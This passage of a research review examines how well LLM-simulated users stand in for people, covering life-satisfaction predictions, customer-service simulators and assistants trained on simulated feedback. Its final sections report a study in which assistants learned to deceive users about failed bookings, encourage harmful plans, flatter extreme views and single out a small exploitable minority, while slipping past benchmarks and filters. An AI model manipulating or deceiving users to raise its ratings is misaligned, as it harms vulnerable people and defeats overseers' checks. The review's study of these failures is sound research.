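If a cheerful opening raises simulated ratings by 0.6 points in both samples but human ratings by only 0.2, the corrected effect is 0.6 + (0.2 − 0.6) = 0.2. The large simulated sample makes the estimate more precise only if simulated answers track human ones reasonably well. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and simulated answers. This correction applies to an estimate of an average effect, not to the reward for each reply during training.

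Simulations can still be useful without such a correction for choosing what to test. Suppose a charity has 20 possible appeals and can afford to test three on people. It needs to know which are likely to work best, and exaggerating all 20 effects fivefold would not change their order. The correlation of 0.85 in the survey experiments supports this use, as does a correlation of 0.92 across the five experiments of Park and colleagues. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* reports lower correlations in 15 very large studies that each compared many interventions, though they were about as good as those of pooled experts. The much weaker correlation in HumanStudy-Bench suggests that rankings are less reliable across very different tasks, such as bargaining games and probability puzzles.

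Uniform exaggeration would also do little harm in training an assistant. If a simulated user exaggerated every effect fivefold, correctness and cheerfulness would keep their relative weights, and the best reply would still score highest. Uneven exaggeration could change those weights. Llama, for example, reacted about eight times too strongly to a label and not at all to politics.

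## Life satisfaction predicted from respondent profiles

The best measurements of dispersion compression, one cause of the inflated effects in simulated experiments, come from studies in which models predict life satisfaction. The researchers didn't manipulate mood, but their results show how much simulated ratings vary when no mood is specified and how strongly models react to other facts about a person.

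### Six models and 93,901 profiles

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, turned the World Values Survey answers of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories into written profiles. Each profile gave the person's age, sex and country, then their answers about family, work, income, religion, trust, recent hardship and how much control they felt they had over their lives. Six current models each rated every person's life satisfaction once from the profile, on a scale of 1 to 10.

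Among people with similar incomes, the real ratings had an average standard deviation of 2.168 points. The six models' predicted ratings varied less, with average standard deviations ranging from 0.864 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 1.642 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Part of the gap comes from instructing the models to answer "as that person would most likely answer", which calls for a best guess. If ten people share a profile and their ratings run from 4 to 10, the best guess may be 7 for all ten, and the variation among them disappears. Powdthavee found that ordinary regression models, which also make best guesses, narrow the spread of ratings too.

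*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) helps estimate how much compression to expect. The study built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own. The profiles explained 19.2% of the variance in people's answers. A model that gave exactly the right average for every profile would therefore have √0.192 = 0.44 times the human standard deviation. Five of Powdthavee's six models fall between 0.40 and 0.47. The surveys and questions differ, so the close match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that these models' answers vary about as much as accurate predictions from the profiles would.

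Gemini's spread, at 0.76 times the human one, may not be as realistic as it looks. If Gemini simply gave the correct average rating for each profile, its spread would be this large only if the profiles explained about 57% of the variance in people's ratings. Suchecki and Florès found that an earlier Gemini model got much of its spread by exaggerating the differences between profiles, which produced about three times as much variance as they did in people. Random variation could also contribute, since Powdthavee used each provider's default randomness settings. He collected only one answer per profile, so the data can't separate random variation from exaggerated differences.

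Compression also varies in simulated political surveys. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), the spread of answers among simulated supporters of the same American party ranged from 0.41 to 0.91 times the human spread.

The models compressed the overall spread but largely kept its pattern across income groups. Poorer people differ more from one another in life satisfaction than richer people do, and all six models reproduced this. In the lowest of the ten income groups, people's spread was 45% above their overall average, and Claude Sonnet 5's was 58% above its own. In the seventh group, the spread was 15% below average for people and 17% below for Claude. No model matched people exactly. In the top group, for example, Claude's spread was 22% above its average, while people's was about equal to theirs.

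### The same shift, a larger effect

Yap and colleagues' estimate for the effect of mood on life satisfaction, d = 0.15, would be about 0.3 points on this scale (0.15 × 2.168). Suppose a bad mood lowered everyone's rating by exactly 0.3 points, both for people and for the models. The effect ratio would be 1, but the standardized effects would differ:

people: d = 0.3 / 2.168 = 0.14

GPT-5.6 Luna: d = 0.3 / 0.864 = 0.35

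| Source of the ratings | Standard deviation | Share of human spread | d for a 0.3-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.168 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.642 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.021 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.977 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.945 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.898 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.864 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

If GPT-5.6 Luna's standardized effect had matched the human effect of 0.14, its ratings would have moved by only 0.12 points, an effect ratio of 0.4. A researcher who compared only standardized effects would therefore accept a simulated user that underreacts and reject one whose ratings move as much as human ratings do.

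The predictions largely kept the income pattern, so the inflation is fairly even across income groups. For Claude it is about 2.2 times in the lowest group, 2.5 in the seventh and 2.0 in the highest. A single correction factor would work reasonably well across incomes for that model, but each model needs its own. Compression on this scale is far too small to explain the eightfold inflation that Park and colleagues found in simulated experiments.

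A shift is easier to detect when ratings vary less. For an 80% chance of detecting the 0.3-point shift, a researcher would need about 820 human ratings of each version but only about 130 from GPT-5.6 Luna. Similarly, when scores vary less at random during training, the policy can learn a weak exploit or a small real improvement after fewer conversations.

The difference in speed may matter less in a long training run than in the human study that follows it. Suh and colleagues trained on 320 conversations per round. If ratings of an assistant had the same spreads as life satisfaction, detecting the shift would take one round of simulated ratings or about five rounds of human ones. Their study with real people had 283 participants. A study of that size with one rating per person would probably miss a 0.3-point effect that the policy had learned in its first few rounds.

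These calculations use differences between people, but Suh and colleagues gave every conversation in a group the same persona, so the relevant variation is how much one simulated user's ratings change between runs. When Suchecki and Florès asked a model to answer repeatedly as the same respondent, the variance of its answers was only 12% of the variance that the profiles left unexplained in people. Its standard deviation was therefore about a third as large (√0.12 = 0.35). This comparison overstates the gap, because real people who answer twice also vary less than people who merely share a profile. Even so, using a fixed persona doesn't appear to remove the problem.

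### What a profile leaves out

A profile describes lasting or slowly changing facts, such as a person's marriage, job and religion. It doesn't include whether they slept badly or had just heard good news when the interviewer arrived. Powdthavee also left out the survey's question about happiness, because it would have revealed too much of the life satisfaction answer. That was sensible for a test of prediction, but it removed the item closest to how the person was feeling.

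The earlier study, *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), ran its models at a temperature of 0, so the same profile should get practically the same rating every time. The simulated users' ratings don't vary with good and bad days unless someone writes those days into the prompt.

People's answers change between surveys, though probably mostly at random. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* (Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues, 2014) cites a correlation between survey waves of about 0.8 for a scale combining five life-satisfaction questions and about 0.60 for a single question. Averaging five answers removes much of the random error, but not the effect of a passing mood on all five.

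Daily feelings vary more. In *Dealing with feelings in adolescence*, teenagers reported their emotions and their satisfaction with the day and with life every evening. Of the variation in the combined score, 58% was within the same teenager from day to day, and the rest was between teenagers. The score consists largely of emotions, so one should not expect a life-satisfaction rating, or a rating of an assistant, to vary as much from day to day.

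Powdthavee's experiment with income suggests that adding the same passing mood to every profile wouldn't restore the missing spread. Powdthavee gave each of 2,000 profiles all ten income levels in turn, changing nothing else. Claude's average prediction rose by 0.154 points per level, but the spread showed no steady rise or fall. Moods would have to differ between respondents or between runs to widen the spread.

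Varying respondents' moods would add very little variation to the ratings if the moods had realistic effects. Suppose a good mood raised the ratings of half of GPT-5.6 Luna's respondents by 0.15 points and a bad mood lowered the other half's by 0.15. The standard deviation would grow from 0.864 to √(0.864² + 0.15²) = 0.877. To reach the human standard deviation of 2.168 through mood alone, the two halves' average ratings would have to differ by about 4 points, roughly 13 times the realistic difference of 0.3. A developer who strengthened the moods until the ratings varied as much as people's would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of mood.

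Most of the missing variation must come from other sources, including lasting differences between countries. After adjusting for individual circumstances, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that countries' average life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level, even though every profile named the country.

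If simulated users have no passing moods, training with them can't teach an assistant to treat users in a bad mood differently, whether to help or exploit them.

### Would a stated mood count too much?

None of these studies added a mood to a profile, so we have to infer its likely effect from how models use other information. The most direct evidence about life satisfaction comes from Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who asked four older models to predict the ratings of 64,000 people in 64 countries. They compared how strongly each fact in the profiles was associated with the real ratings and with the predicted ones. Their data come from the same wave of the World Values Survey as Powdthavee's, so the two studies are not independent.

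The models exaggerated how much unemployment and poor health lower life satisfaction. They also gave education and the importance of democracy more weight than the real ratings support. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to how prominent these subjects are in writing about well-being. Mood is also prominent in that writing, and the famous early experiments reported a large effect, so a model could easily give "in a terrible mood" too much weight.

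One of their experiments gave the models invented research papers that linked life satisfaction to absurd habits, such as listening to unicorn voices. GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama changed their predictions for those habits and also for habits the papers hadn't mentioned, depending on how similar the wording was. Claude 3.5 Haiku generalized much less. If the classic findings on mood influence models similarly, a model might apply them to anything that sounds related to mood, such as a missed bus.

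Other research finds that models rely too heavily on facts about people when predicting their attitudes. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that Americans' political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in simulated answers. Compression contributes to the higher figures, because a difference between groups explains more of the total variation when answers vary less within each group. But the models also exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold, and the larger models did no better.

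Suchecki and Florès found that the fact closest in meaning to the question tends to dominate the answer. When they removed the most influential fact, the second most influential dominated instead for 13 of the 15 questions. "In a terrible mood" is closer in meaning to a question about life satisfaction than to one about whether an assistant converted a file correctly, so a simulated user might overweight mood when rating life satisfaction and ignore it when rating the file conversion. Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, also found especially large overestimates for climate messages that asked people to imagine a situation, such as their own future.

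There is also good evidence that models don't overweight everything the prompt mentions. The models in the 64-country study gave too little weight to perceived freedom, which the profiles stated and which strongly predicts people's life satisfaction. They also underestimated the effect of income once other circumstances were taken into account. For the newer models Powdthavee tested, predicted life satisfaction rose slightly more steeply with income than people's actual life satisfaction did. This doesn't show that the models overweighted income itself, because the overall rise also reflects the better health and jobs that often accompany a higher income.

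Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models on profiles of Lithuanian employees, changing one fact at a time. Switching a profile between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved the simulated answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, while real managers and other employees differed by 0.46. For education, the simulated shift was 0.33 and the real difference was 0.44. Real managers also differ from their colleagues in other ways, so changing the role alone should perhaps have moved the answers by less than 0.46. Even so, any exaggeration here seems far smaller than the fortyfold exaggeration for banks.

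Simulated users therefore seem more likely than not to overweight a bluntly stated mood when they rate life satisfaction, but the evidence isn't enough to guess by how much. Tak and colleagues' work with fear prompts also suggests overweighting, since the prompts changed a model's gambling far more than fear changes people's. The evidence for overweighting is weaker for ratings of an assistant.

Researchers could easily run a direct test by adding one of three lines to the same profile: the person is in a terrible mood, missed their bus this morning, or had toast for breakfast. The toast line would be the neutral control. For comparison, a bad mood should lower people's ratings by roughly 0.3 points. Researchers should also check whether the added line changes how the model uses the rest of the profile. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues told Claude that life satisfaction is usually lower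 in sub-Saharan Africa, its predictions for Latin America changed as well.

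## People and simulated customers rating the same assistant

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play customers of the same assistant, then compared their behavior and ratings. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people, and the model whose ratings the researchers examined most closely gave more generous ratings than people did. The study doesn't directly test whether a lack of frustration explains the generous ratings.

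### 451 people and 31 simulators

The comparison uses τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. In each of 165 tasks, the customer has a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and the assistant has a database and a set of company rules. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the same customers, and separately had 31 models play them. The assistant was always GPT-5.2. Three people attempted each task, producing 495 human conversations.

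Afterwards, people answered eight rating questions about whether the assistant had completed the task, its efficiency, the number of clarifying questions, the effort of answering them, how human it felt, how smoothly the conversation went, its overall performance and whether they would use it again.

The researchers sorted customers' behavior into four groups. Communication style includes message length and politeness. Information covers how many details customers give and how early. Clarification covers hedging, certainty and questions. Reaction, the group closest to mood, covers emotional words such as "ugh", accusations such as "unacceptable" and changes of approach such as "let's try".

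If a behavior has rate M in the model's messages and rate H in people's, its score is

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so the score is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100 = 48. A simulator polite in only 4.8% of its messages would get the same score, so you can't tell from a low score whether a simulator does something too much or too little.

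The combined index averages the four behavior scores, an outcome score and a rating score. The outcome score is 100 minus the average gap, in percentage points, between the assistant's success rates with people and with the simulator on tasks of similar difficulty. The rating score is 100 minus the average difference between human and simulated ratings, as a percentage of the scale.

| Who played the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
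|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22.1 | 55.7 | 72.1 | 56.9 | 85.7 | 78.3 | 61.8 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

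DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, but Claude 3 Haiku's ratings were the closest to people's, even though its index ranked only 26th of 31. Most of the index measures how a model writes, so it would mislead a developer choosing a model to supply ratings.

The human rating score of 97.4 looks too high. It would mean that people's answers differed by 2.6% of the scale on average, but a single step on a three-option question is 50% of the scale. The figure may come from comparing group averages instead of individual answers, which would exaggerate the models' disadvantage. Even if people scored only 75 on this component, their index would still be about 89.

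### Polite customers

The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which simulated customers volunteer information early and stay cooperative when something goes wrong.

In one airline task, a booking number turned out to belong to a different trip. The human customer became increasingly curt, repeating "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologized, asked for help and told the assistant to add three bags to that booking anyway.

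The counts show simulated customers' lack of frustration less clearly than such examples do. Simulated customers used less accusatory language than people, and GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. On a smaller set of 50 tasks, though, GPT-5-mini changed its approach less often than people did (8% against 12%). Both used emotional words in 1.3% of messages, and people in this study rarely put their annoyance into words.

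Annoyed people may instead write shorter messages, which the emotional word list would miss. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's. But calm people also type as little as they can. The counts for changes of approach are too broad, because they would include a customer who simply wants a luggage set "in red instead". They also cover the whole conversation, not just the messages after a mistake.

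The participants were role-playing too. Someone paid to play a traveler loses nothing when the booking fails, so real customers probably get more frustrated. If so, the gap between simulated and real customers may be larger than the study suggests.

### GPT-5.1's generous ratings

Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1's ratings in detail because its agreement with people was close to the average for the models. It rated the assistant's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, a gap of 55% of the scale because the question had only three options. Its ratings were also 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the assistant again, on a five-option question, and about 0.7 points higher overall, or 18% of the scale. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 points.

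GPT-5.1's ratings were therefore most generous for the experience, which a user's feelings should affect most. One possible explanation is that a simulated user writes polite messages after every mistake, rereads them when rating the conversation, and judges a bad conversation to be pleasant because the messages show no frustration.

That can't explain these results, because GPT-5.1 was rating the human participants' conversations. Its input included their curt replies and accusations, and it still rated the assistant more generously than they did. A lack of frustration in simulated messages and leniency in ratings are therefore separate problems, and a simulated user that both writes and rates could have both.

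GPT-5.1 also hadn't taken part in the conversations it rated, while the participants knew how long they had waited and how tired they were of retyping an order number. A person reading someone else's transcript might give generous ratings too, so the gap could come from rating as an observer as well as from being a model. Having other people rate the same transcripts would separate the two effects.

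The quality checks could also have hidden some mood effects. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to remove careless participants, partly by checking whether their survey answers matched the conversation. A participant who gave a smooth conversation a low rating because of a bad mood could look careless. In a trial with 51 conversations, the check rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had judged acceptable.

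People's ratings depended on more than the benchmark's definition of success. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it scored as successes. Mood could have contributed to these differences, but there are more ordinary explanations. Customers can't see the database that determines the official score, and some of the benchmark's tasks contain errors.

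The researchers didn't manipulate anyone's mood or compare ratings of the same reply with and without a cheerful opening, so the 1.11 and 0.83 points are level errors, not effect ratios. Level errors can still leave little room for higher ratings. On the human-likeness question, GPT-5.1's ratings were on average 1.11 points too high, which put their average at most 0.89 points below the top of the scale.

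GPT-5.1's leniency may also vary between conversations. If the model does not account for annoyance, its ratings should exceed people's by more in conversations with angry customers than in those with calm ones. The existing transcripts could provide a first check, although angry customers may also have received worse service.

Simulated users also judge too positively outside customer service. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared simulated answers with those of 2,073 people in 29 tests of website and app designs. GPT-4.1 picked the same favorite as people in 53% of tasks, and the simulated explanations tended to be too positive about the designs. The researchers are affiliated with a company that provides software for testing designs on real users, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

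### A deliberately bad shopping assistant

In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google (2026) came closer to manipulating users' experience. They asked 897 people to shop for clothes by chatting with an assistant. Without telling participants, they sent about 80% of the shopping tasks to a good assistant and the rest to a bad one. The bad assistant subtly misread requests, asked about irrelevant details, offered fun facts and used a weakened product search.

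After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and ticked the feelings they had had at each step. They reported being satisfied 38% of the time with the good assistant and 23% with the bad one. They reported frustration only 16% of the time with the bad assistant, even though it was designed to be annoying, compared with 6% for the good one. Confusion was 10% with the bad assistant and 6% with the good one. Participants knew they were testing a prototype that might work badly, which may have softened their reactions.

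The researchers then had three kinds of simulated user talk to both assistants, with 300 conversations for each combination. The first had only a prompt. The second also received three similar human conversations as examples at every step. The third was a Gemini model fine-tuned on the human conversations.

Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a summary also called *ConvApparel*, report that the prompted simulator remained unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant. Like people, the other two simulators showed noticeably more frustration and rejected more suggestions, even when their examples or training data came only from conversations with the good assistant.

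The prompted simulator's instructions told the model to identify its emotions, said these would probably become more negative if it made no progress, and allowed it to leave if annoyed. They still didn't produce human-like annoyance. The emotion-induction experiments showed a similarly weak reaction to situations that only implied a feeling.

Fine-tuning on human conversations brought some simulated behaviors much closer to human behavior than others. Meshi and colleagues measured the distance between simulated and human behavior on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. With the bad assistant, the distance for accepting recommendations was 0.20 for the prompted simulator and 0.02 for the model fine-tuned only on good-assistant conversations. For conversation length, the distances were 0.87 and 0.44, so the fine-tuned model's conversation lengths were still far from realistic.

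A fair comparison of the fall in satisfaction uses the same judge for both human and simulated conversations, as the researchers did. People reported their own satisfaction, which fell by 15 points, while another language model inferred the simulated users' satisfaction from transcripts. When that model judged the human conversations, it exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. Dividing the simulated fall by people's 15-point fall would therefore give an effect ratio above 1 even for a simulator that behaved exactly like people.

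A person's feelings are also hard to infer from a transcript. The judge's satisfaction ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.165 with participants' own, so, ignoring ties, it put about 58% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Human observers did no better, at 0.155, but they agreed fairly well with the judge (0.579). This supports the suspicion that GPT-5.1 disagreed with the τ-bench customers partly because it was an observer.

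The bad assistant got lower ratings because it performed worse, so this isn't a mood effect. There would be a mood effect if a bad conversation lowered the rating of the next, unrelated one.

The public ConvApparel data might already contain evidence of this. Each participant had four shopping tasks, so some people used the good assistant immediately after the bad one. If the researchers assigned the assistant independently for each task, there should be roughly 500 such conversations, compared with about 2,000 in which people used the good assistant twice in a row. The ratings would show whether a bad conversation leads to assimilation or contrast. Simulated users could go through the same sequences with the earlier conversation still in their prompt, which would provide both the human and simulated effects needed to calculate an effect ratio.

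### Different simulators and speakers

The size of any gap also depends on which simulator and which people are compared. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The assistant's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, so a developer who switched simulators could mistake the difference for an improvement in the assistant.

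The team also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. The American participants spoke either Standard American English or African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

| American participants | Assistant's success rate | Average gap from simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
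| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The difference in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was larger, at 19 points, among participants aged 55 or over, though that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Part of the average gap comes from how Seshadri and colleagues measured difficulty. They grouped tasks by how often the assistant had succeeded in five simulated runs. People in the United States succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks with no simulated successes, but if an estimate of zero is wrong, it must be too low. An assistant with a true success rate of 30% on a task would fail all five runs about 17% of the time. This measurement error affects all groups of speakers, so it doesn't explain why the gap was larger for one dialect than for the other.

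Simulated customers used polite words in 39.2% of their messages, about twice the human rate of 19.9%. When the researchers told the simulator to be less polite, its success rates moved closer to those of speakers of African American Vernacular English and participants in India and Kenya, but further from those of Standard American English speakers and Nigerians. The change was at most about 6 points for any of these groups, but it suggests that no single level of politeness would make the simulator match all of them.

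The study didn't collect satisfaction ratings, but it implies that an effect ratio for "people" could hide large differences between groups. If the assistant fails some speakers more often, those speakers have more reason to be frustrated, and a simulator modeled on the average customer wouldn't reproduce that difference.

### Attempts to make simulators more human

More realistic simulators appear to be worth the effort, since Suh and colleagues found that they produced stronger assistants. One approach is to train a model specifically to imitate users, but the four such models that Zhou and colleagues tested all scored well below DeepSeek-V3.1. UserLM-8B scored 62.0 and HumanLM-opinion scored 46.9.

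UserLM sometimes switched roles and introduced itself as a customer service agent. It also expressed certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people. But its reaction score of 80.0 was higher than that of every model except GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, so training on users' messages may have helped with the behavior closest to mood. Its ratings were not realistic, though. UserLM, HumanLM and a third specialized model, CoSER, had the three lowest rating scores of all 31 models. These three models are small and weren't trained on τ-bench conversations, so the result doesn't rule out specialized training. The fine-tuned shopping simulator did better after training on conversations from the same kind of task.

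An approach that takes fewer resources is to describe the missing behavior in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They tested this prompt on 50 tasks.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
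| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Changes of approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Reaction score | – | 73.6 | 50.1 |
| Combined index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made the simulator less polite and slower to give details, as intended. But the simulator also expressed uncertainty twice as often, and it used emotional words less often despite being told to show frustration. The reaction score fell too far for emotional words and changes of approach alone to explain, so the rate of accusations must also have moved further from the human rate. We can't tell from the score whether the simulator accused the assistant too rarely or too often.

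Other instructions have the opposite effect. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined the personality instructions that τ-bench includes in some tasks, such as "You are extremely distraught". Llama 3 70B responded with stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini used frustrated words at a rate of 16.7% with these instructions and 2.1% without them, while GPT-4o's rate hardly changed (1.2% and 0.9%).

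GPT-5-mini's messages therefore contained too little emotion under one prompt and probably far too much under another. The studies used different word lists and assistants, but the wording of the instructions may also matter. A model told to be "extremely distraught" can write that way from the first message, but to show frustration after errors it has to detect an error and respond in proportion. A blunt mood instruction could also produce a large effect in one model and almost none in another.

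Zhu and colleagues suggest replacing such instructions with examples of how real people write. They built 7,275 profiles from WildChat conversations. Each profile has up to 15 commands, such as using "hmm" to show hesitation, with quotations from the user where possible to show how strongly to apply each one. In a test on 600 conversations, GPT-4o compared simulated users with the real ones on five aspects of behavior. The profiles raised the share of matches from 24.2% to 45.3%. For personality and emotional tone, the share rose from 7.2% to 39.0%.

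This is a substantial improvement, but most of the simulated users still didn't match the real person's emotional tone. The profiles also describe how someone usually writes, which is closer to a disposition than a passing mood. The researchers didn't test whether the profiles made satisfaction ratings more realistic.

In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) convert a whole conversation into a list of numbers that represents the user's behavior, and a small model turns this into instructions for a simulator. They tested the method on 483 human conversations from the study by Zhou and colleagues. It reproduced the assistant's success rates and typical failures better than other persona methods did. The simulators that wrote most like people didn't always produce the most realistic outcomes. A simulator could likewise write realistically but give unrealistic ratings, since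 a person in a bad mood can type the same messages as on a good day and still rate the assistant lower.

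## Assistants trained on simulated feedback

A simulated user's quirks matter more when its ratings are used to train an assistant. Researchers have trained assistants with simulated users that reward bad behavior, users whose simulated feelings serve as the reward, and users that need help with a task.

### Four ways to please a simulated user

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether an assistant would learn to manipulate users who reward it for doing so. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had behaved almost entirely harmlessly beforehand, in four kinds of conversation.

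| Scenario | What raises the rating | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| A therapy chat with someone tempted to gamble, steal or take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| A booking that fails without the user seeing the error | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, change the subject or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice for someone unsure whether to try something risky | Trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
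| A political question that reveals the user's views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 different openings for these conversations. In one, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considers selling medication from her pharmacy and replacing it after a big win. The trained assistant called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory closely.

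A second copy of Llama played the user and rated the assistant's messages from 1 to 10. In the advice scenario, Llama wrote the user's messages but GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings, because Llama's weren't realistic enough. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each, so an even split between 7 and 8 counted as 7.5. They then gave a thumbs up to the top sixteenth of the 160 conversations in each environment and a thumbs down to the bottom sixteenth, or ten of each.

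The training method, KTO, makes replies with a thumbs up more probable and those with a thumbs down less probable. The assistant then holds new conversations and the cycle repeats. Unlike GRPO, KTO doesn't need several attempts at the same conversation, so the top sixteenth came from comparing conversations with different users. A user who began in a generous mood could give the assistant a thumbs up it hadn't earned. This probably added more noise than bias, since the assistant couldn't choose its users.

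Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The advice scenario comes closest to a mood effect. After the assistant's first reply, a model estimates how likely the user is to take the risky action, and the program uses that estimate to decide at random whether they do. Users who take it have a good experience and may then rate the assistant's next message higher. The assistant learned to bring about the good experience, and so received a higher rating for a later message that was no better. The researchers built this link between experience and rating into the simulation, and they call the setup unrealistic. The result shows that an assistant can learn to exploit such a link, but not that simulated users have one without being programmed to.

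### When only 2% of users are exploitable

Williams and colleagues simulated two kinds of users in their therapy-chat scenario, because most people would presumably not reward an assistant for encouraging them to steal. "Gameable" users, whose background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the assistant, rewarded such encouragement, while the others rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else.

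The cue can be arbitrary. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in the person's favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The assistant learned the harmful behavior faster than with the notes about gullibility, perhaps because models are more careful with someone described as gullible. In another version, the openings were identical, so the assistant could tell users apart only by how they continued the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

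An assistant could presumably learn to recognize signs of mood in the same way. If irritable people rated flattery more generously, the assistant could learn to flatter only people whose messages seem irritable.

An average effect ratio could easily miss this. Suppose encouragement raises gameable users' ratings by 5 points and doesn't affect other users' ratings. If 2% of users are gameable, the average shift is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points, which few studies could detect. Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks also missed the problem. With 2% gameable users, the assistant scored about the same on them after training as before.

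### Safeguards

One safeguard was to mix ordinary safety training data into every round. Even when this made up three-quarters of the data, it did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy chats. It did improve the benchmark scores, which therefore overstated how much safer the assistant had become.

Filtering out harmful conversations before training worked better but not reliably. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the filter and tried four versions, including one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly best.

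In the booking scenario, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions stated that users couldn't see the booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the assistant still learned harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that remained.

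### Were the ratings realistic?

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every scenario, but call it "plausibly realistic for at least certain minorities of users". People like agreement, often give a rating before the consequences are clear, and can't see everything an assistant does. A few may reward harmful behavior on purpose. The researchers also concede that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it would be.

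This defense is reasonable, and the 2% result strengthens it, because a small minority is enough. But it doesn't show whether simulated users and people have the same weaknesses. The researchers say the faulty feedback came partly from the models and partly from their prompts. In the therapy chats with two kinds of user, they gave the raters different instructions for each kind, so the weakness there, at least, came largely from those instructions.

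### From simulated feelings to a reward

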